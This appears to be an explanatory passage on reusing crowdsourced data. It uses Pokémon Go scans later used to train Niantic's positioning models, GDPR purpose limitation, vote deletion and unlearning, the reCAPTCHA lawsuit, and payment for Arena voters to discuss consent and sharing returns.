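A collector may later want to train a different model on its players' votes, sell the votes, or pass them to a buyer of the business. Players may want their votes deleted or want a share of the money. The best-known dispute of this kind is about Pokémon Go, whose players supplied films of places rather than preferences. The dispute is relevant to preference data because any company that trains a model on players' contributions can later find a new customer for the model.

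### What Pokémon Go's players scanned

Pokémon Go is a mobile game from 2016 in which players walk to real landmarks, called PokéStops, to collect items and catch virtual creatures. In October 2020 its developer, Niantic, added tasks in which players filmed a landmark with their phones, as Pokémon GO (2020) announced on the game's website. Only players at level 20 or above could take part. According to SuperParent's *Pokemon Go AR Mapping Tasks*, a good scan took 20 to 30 seconds, ideally with the player walking in a full circle around the landmark, and earned the player an item such as a Rare Candy or a chance to catch a Pokémon.

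Scanning was optional. Niantic told players that a scan recorded images, the time and place, and the phone's movement. It said it would use this data to build 3D maps for "new types of AR experiences", meaning games and apps that add virtual objects to a camera's view. It also promised to blur faces and licence plates. Niantic didn't mention robots, drones or other companies in this explanation.

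Niantic's legal terms were much broader. Prima Games' *Pokemon GO Update* reproduces an older version, which gave Niantic a permanent, transferable licence to use players' content for running its services. Niantic's *Terms of Service* (29 May 2025) has a separate clause for scans, which also covers their use in the products and technologies of any company that receives them. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reports that players who opted in to scanning accepted extra terms that let Niantic pass the scans on.

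Hackaday (2026) concludes from the clause on scans that players agreed to commercial reuse when they installed the game. But the older version of the terms has no such clause, so many players accepted different wording. DroneXL reports that in late May 2025 the games company Scopely completed its $3.5 billion purchase of Niantic's games. The mapping technology and the scans went to a new company, Niantic Spatial.

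### From scans to a positioning model

Niantic used the scans to build a Visual Positioning System, which works out where a camera is by comparing its picture with a 3D map. Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024) reported in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* that players had scanned 10 million places and were adding about a million scans a week. Niantic had trained small neural networks for individual places, and planned to combine what they had learned in one large model. A model trained on thousands of churches can make a good guess at the back of a church from scans of its front, which a network trained only on those scans can't do. Each scan may therefore improve positioning in places that nobody has filmed.

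News reports disagree about how much data players supplied. *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (NL Times, 2026) reports nearly 30 billion scans, while *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) reports 30 billion images. The second figure is far more plausible. At a million scans a week, players would need nearly 600 years to make 30 billion scans. Each scan contains hundreds of images, so at that rate and 300 images per scan, players could have supplied 30 billion images in about two years.

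In November 2024, before any defence deal, a former British Army officer publicly asked Brian McClendon, a Niantic executive, whether armed forces might buy such models. According to 404 Media, McClendon replied that "adding amplitude to war" was obviously an issue.

In March 2026 Niantic Spatial announced that its system would guide delivery robots run by Coco Robotics. Three months earlier it had announced a partnership with Vantor, a US defence and intelligence contractor. Their joint press release (Vantor, 2025) describes a system for places where an enemy is jamming or faking GPS signals. Niantic Spatial's software would locate people and vehicles on the ground, and Vantor's software would locate drones by comparing their camera images with Vantor's terrain data. Both programs would use the same coordinates.

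### What the companies have confirmed

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that players' scans had helped develop a system intended for military drones and robots. According to NL Times' account of the report, Vantor said it would not use Pokémon Go data directly but declined to say whether the model it planned to use had been trained on scans. Niantic Spatial had earlier told Trouw that the scans trained an "early version" of its model. The company had nothing new to say about the defence partnership.

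Both companies soon said that Vantor had not received the scans under the partnership, but that the scans had helped train Niantic's foundation models, the general models behind its products (Taylor, 2026, *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, The Guardian). Niantic Spatial added in a statement to Kotaku that the models don't contain a copy of the scans or give access to them.

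| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scans helped train Niantic's models | Confirmed by Niantic Spatial |
| Niantic Spatial and Vantor are building a positioning system that includes drones | Announced by both companies |
| Vantor received the scans | Denied by both companies |
| The model in the joint system learned from the scans | Likely, but neither company has confirmed which version it will use |
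| The model already guides military drones | No public evidence |
| The scans are part of Vantor's US Army terrain contract | No public evidence, according to The Decoder |

The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* distinguishes between these claims, but several headlines do not. Hawkins's *Your Pokémon Go Camera Data Was Actually Used* (2026) presents the scans as training data for "a military spy drone system". The summary of Miró Julià's *De caçar Pikachus a guiar drons militars* (2026) describes a model that already directs military drones. The A.V. Club (2026) corrected its claim that the scans had trained drones. Schenck (2026), in *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?*, found nothing directly linking Vantor's work to the scans. In the announced design, the drones rely on Vantor's terrain data, so the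 scans probably contribute more to positioning on the ground.

Niantic Spatial says it no longer receives data from Pokémon Go. Mein-MMO's *Pokémon GO quietly removes an annoying feature in the game* (2026) reports that the scanning tasks have disappeared from the game. Neither change affects the models Niantic has already trained.

Floris De Hingh, a player who had filmed inside his own apartment, told Trouw that he had never imagined a military use and strongly opposed the US war against Iran. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, also told Trouw that players had been misled, but he thought it would be good if such a system helped Ukraine defend itself.

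Even if the companies are right that Vantor never received the scans, players can still object that their scans helped. Similarly, a studio that promises never to share players' votes could train a reward model on them and license it to anyone. If players are likely to care who uses the model, the promise has to cover the model as well as the votes.

### When is a new use compatible?

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge a new use, the organisation must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards it has. It must also tell people before the new use begins. If it originally relied on their consent, it will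 usually need to ask again.

Under this test, a military positioning system has little connection with a game about catching creatures, and few players would have expected it. The blurring of faces and plates counts in the company's favour. The GDPR may not apply at all to a blurred film of a statue with no link to the player who made it. De Hingh objects to helping a war, which is different from a complaint about privacy. Purpose limitation protects people from misuse of information about them, but it does not give contributors a general veto over products built with their help. A collector who wants to give contributors a veto can write it into the licence, for example by ruling out military use and requiring any buyer to accept the same limit.

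For preference data, the most likely new uses are training, sale and transfer to another company.

**From ranking to training.** Suppose an arena told visitors only that their votes would rank AI models, and now wants to train a model on the data. If it removes player IDs, it has a reasonable case for reusing votes on ready-made pictures, because the purposes are related and the votes reveal little. The case is weaker for requests that visitors typed, because a model trained on the text may later repeat parts of it, while a ranking uses only the win or loss from each request. Arena avoids much of this problem by telling visitors in its FAQ that it shares conversations with developers who are working to improve their models.

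**From research to sale.** The GDPR generally treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers protect the people in the data. It has no similar rule for a university that collects votes for a study and then wants to sell them. The volunteers came to help science, which counts against treating the sale as compatible, so the university should ask them first. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in April 2025, and started selling evaluations that September. People who vote now do so under the company's policy. If Arena wanted to sell data from its research years, it would need to check what it told visitors at the time.

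Selling a company doesn't necessarily change the purpose for which its data is used. A buyer that keeps running an arena in the same way can usually keep using the votes, though it has to tell European visitors who now holds their data. An AI developer that buys the arena mainly for its chat logs has a new purpose, so it has to pass the compatibility test or ask for consent. A clause that allows the transfer doesn't by itself permit the new use. Niantic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), for instance, has a transfer clause that calls personal data "a business asset" that may go to a buyer.

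US law depends more on what the company that collected the data promised. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had offered its customers' details for sale after promising never to share them. The FTC proposed to allow a sale only to a business in a related market that bought the whole company and kept the promise. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

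Purpose limitation also matters when a site closes without a buyer. It is unclear what happened to users' requests and votes when Yupp shut down, and closing the site wouldn't have recalled any data it had already sold to AI companies. A collector can prevent this uncertainty by stating at the start that it will delete the data within, say, 90 days of closing, and by requiring customers to delete their copies when their licences end.

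### Taking votes back

A collector can't delete a player's votes if it has removed every player ID, because it can't tell which votes are theirs. One solution is to store the votes under a random code and keep the link between player and code only on the player's phone. The player can then request deletion without giving a name, but not after losing the phone.

A collector can easily delete votes from its own dataset and can leave them out of future releases, but it can't delete them from copies that other people have already downloaded. Correcting a ranking is also easy, because the collector can recalculate the Bradley-Terry scores without the deleted votes. For example, if 7,500 of 10,000 votes favour A over B, and a player who chose A 80 times withdraws, A's lead in Bradley-Terry score falls from 1.10 to 1.09.

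Votes are harder to remove from a trained reward model than from a dataset. Training spreads each vote's influence across many of the model's parameters, so there is no single entry to delete. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the votes. If the developer has already used the reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot needs retraining too.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that takes less computation but requires planning. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions. If there are ten parts and all of a player's votes are in one of them, the developer retrains one small model instead of ten when that player withdraws. But each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make the predictions worse.

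Few companies offer anything like this. Niantic's privacy policy let players stop sharing scans only "on a going-forward basis", and Hackaday reads the policy as giving them no way to remove earlier scans. Van den Hoven thinks it is difficult to identify which parts of the model came from the game.

The law doesn't generally require a developer to retrain a model whenever someone withdraws. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. People can still ask a company to erase their personal data, which may include data that a model has memorised. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

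The FTC has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. These cases show that a company can lose its models as well as its data if it handles consent poorly. Both began with improper collection or retention, however, so they don't show that a company must delete a model when a properly informed player changes their mind.

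A studio can make withdrawal more useful by publishing its training dates. If training starts on 1 March, the studio leaves out every vote withdrawn before then, and later withdrawals apply to the next version of the model. The studio should also set a date for retiring the old version, because a withdrawn vote could otherwise influence a product for years.

### reCAPTCHA and the value of a few seconds

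The question of payment reached a US court through reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from software. A team led by Luis von Ahn, co-inventor of the ESP Game, created it. Early versions showed two distorted words. The answer to one was already known, so it was used to check that the visitor was human. The other was a word that text-recognition programs had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper, and visitors' answers helped to transcribe it.

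These labels had right answers, so comparing several people's answers worked well. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) reported that people had transcribed over 440 million words in about a year, with 99.1% accuracy. Google bought the system in 2009 and later asked visitors to type house numbers from Street View photographs and to select pictures containing objects such as street signs.

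In 2015 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had typed two words to open a Gmail account, sued Google for using the second word to get free work. A federal court in California dismissed the case, *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*, in February 2016. The court found that she hadn't plausibly shown that a reasonable person who knew Google profited from the second word would have refused a free account. It reasoned that typing the word took a few seconds and that Google's gain didn't mean she had lost anything.

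The decision helps companies that ask for an occasional vote, but the court didn't decide whether Rojas-Lozano was owed wages, because she relied on consumer law and on the argument that Google had unfairly enriched itself. The court's reasoning also fits a person who gives 2,000 votes less well than one who types a single word. AOL eventually paid $15 million to settle a suit for wages by volunteers who had run its chat rooms in return for free access. Some of them had fixed shifts and reports to file, and a game that sets schedules or quotas for its players is closer to that case.

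### Are Arena's voters unpaid workers?

Arena, whose ranking votes come from unpaid visitors, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. The figure is recent sales projected over a full year, so Arena hadn't yet earned that much. According to The Next Web, customers pay for what they use, which makes future income less certain than it would be with subscriptions. Investors had valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January.

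The exchange is arguably fair because visitors get free answers from expensive models. Arena earned about $8.3 million a month in revenue, or 83 cents for each of its 10 million monthly visitors. A comparison between two expensive models costs about 29 cents, so someone who makes three a month receives answers worth more than 83 cents. If both models are cheap, at about a cent per answer, a visitor would need around 42 comparisons to receive that much. Visitors also choose their own questions and can leave without voting, as they do after most conversations.

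The opposing case is that Arena sells the results of its visitors' judgements to companies that would otherwise pay people for them. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback from paid workers. Free access is also worth less when a visitor could get a similar answer from another free chatbot. An average hides large differences between visitors, since a regular who carefully compares long answers receives the same access as someone who never votes.

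The exchange seems fair for someone who comes with a real question and spends ten seconds voting on the answers. It is harder to defend for someone who invents questions to help a public research project and doesn't know that a company sells the results. Arena could reduce this problem by putting a sentence about its paid evaluations beside the vote buttons.

Arena could probably afford to pay for votes, but each voter would get very little. At $12 an hour, the rate Sauermann and Franzoni used for volunteers, ten seconds of voting is worth about 3 cents. All 82 million votes on the platform would have cost about $2.7 million, or $16 million if each took a minute. Payment would also create the same incentive to rush that Yupp's scratch cards create.

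### Sharing the returns

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that technology companies should treat users' data as the product of work instead of a free by-product. It suggests that organisations similar to trade unions could bargain for users, because one person's data is worth too little to give that person any power. The idea suits voting on Arena, where losing one visitor would make little difference but a group representing the most active voters could ask for money, open data or limits on new uses. It would be hard to decide whom such a group represents, because many visitors have no account and vote only once or twice.

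A company could instead put a fixed share of its revenue into a common fund. At 5 per cent, a company with annual revenue of $100 million would contribute $5 million a year. Split among 10 million people, that would be 50 cents each, but a single fund could pay for panels of people who rarely visit arenas, or for public datasets in neglected languages. Nobody would earn more by voting faster. Voters should help choose the projects, because a company that controlled the fund might use it for research it would have done anyway.

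Publishing the data gives the public something in return without paying anyone. compar:IA publishes its votes, and Arena shares a portion of its own. Small developers and universities can then use data they couldn't afford to collect, but so can the largest AI companies, which have the most computing power to use it. Publication is also the hardest use to reverse. A collector could publish votes on ready-made pairs for everyone and share the requests users typed only with approved researchers who agree to carry out later deletions.
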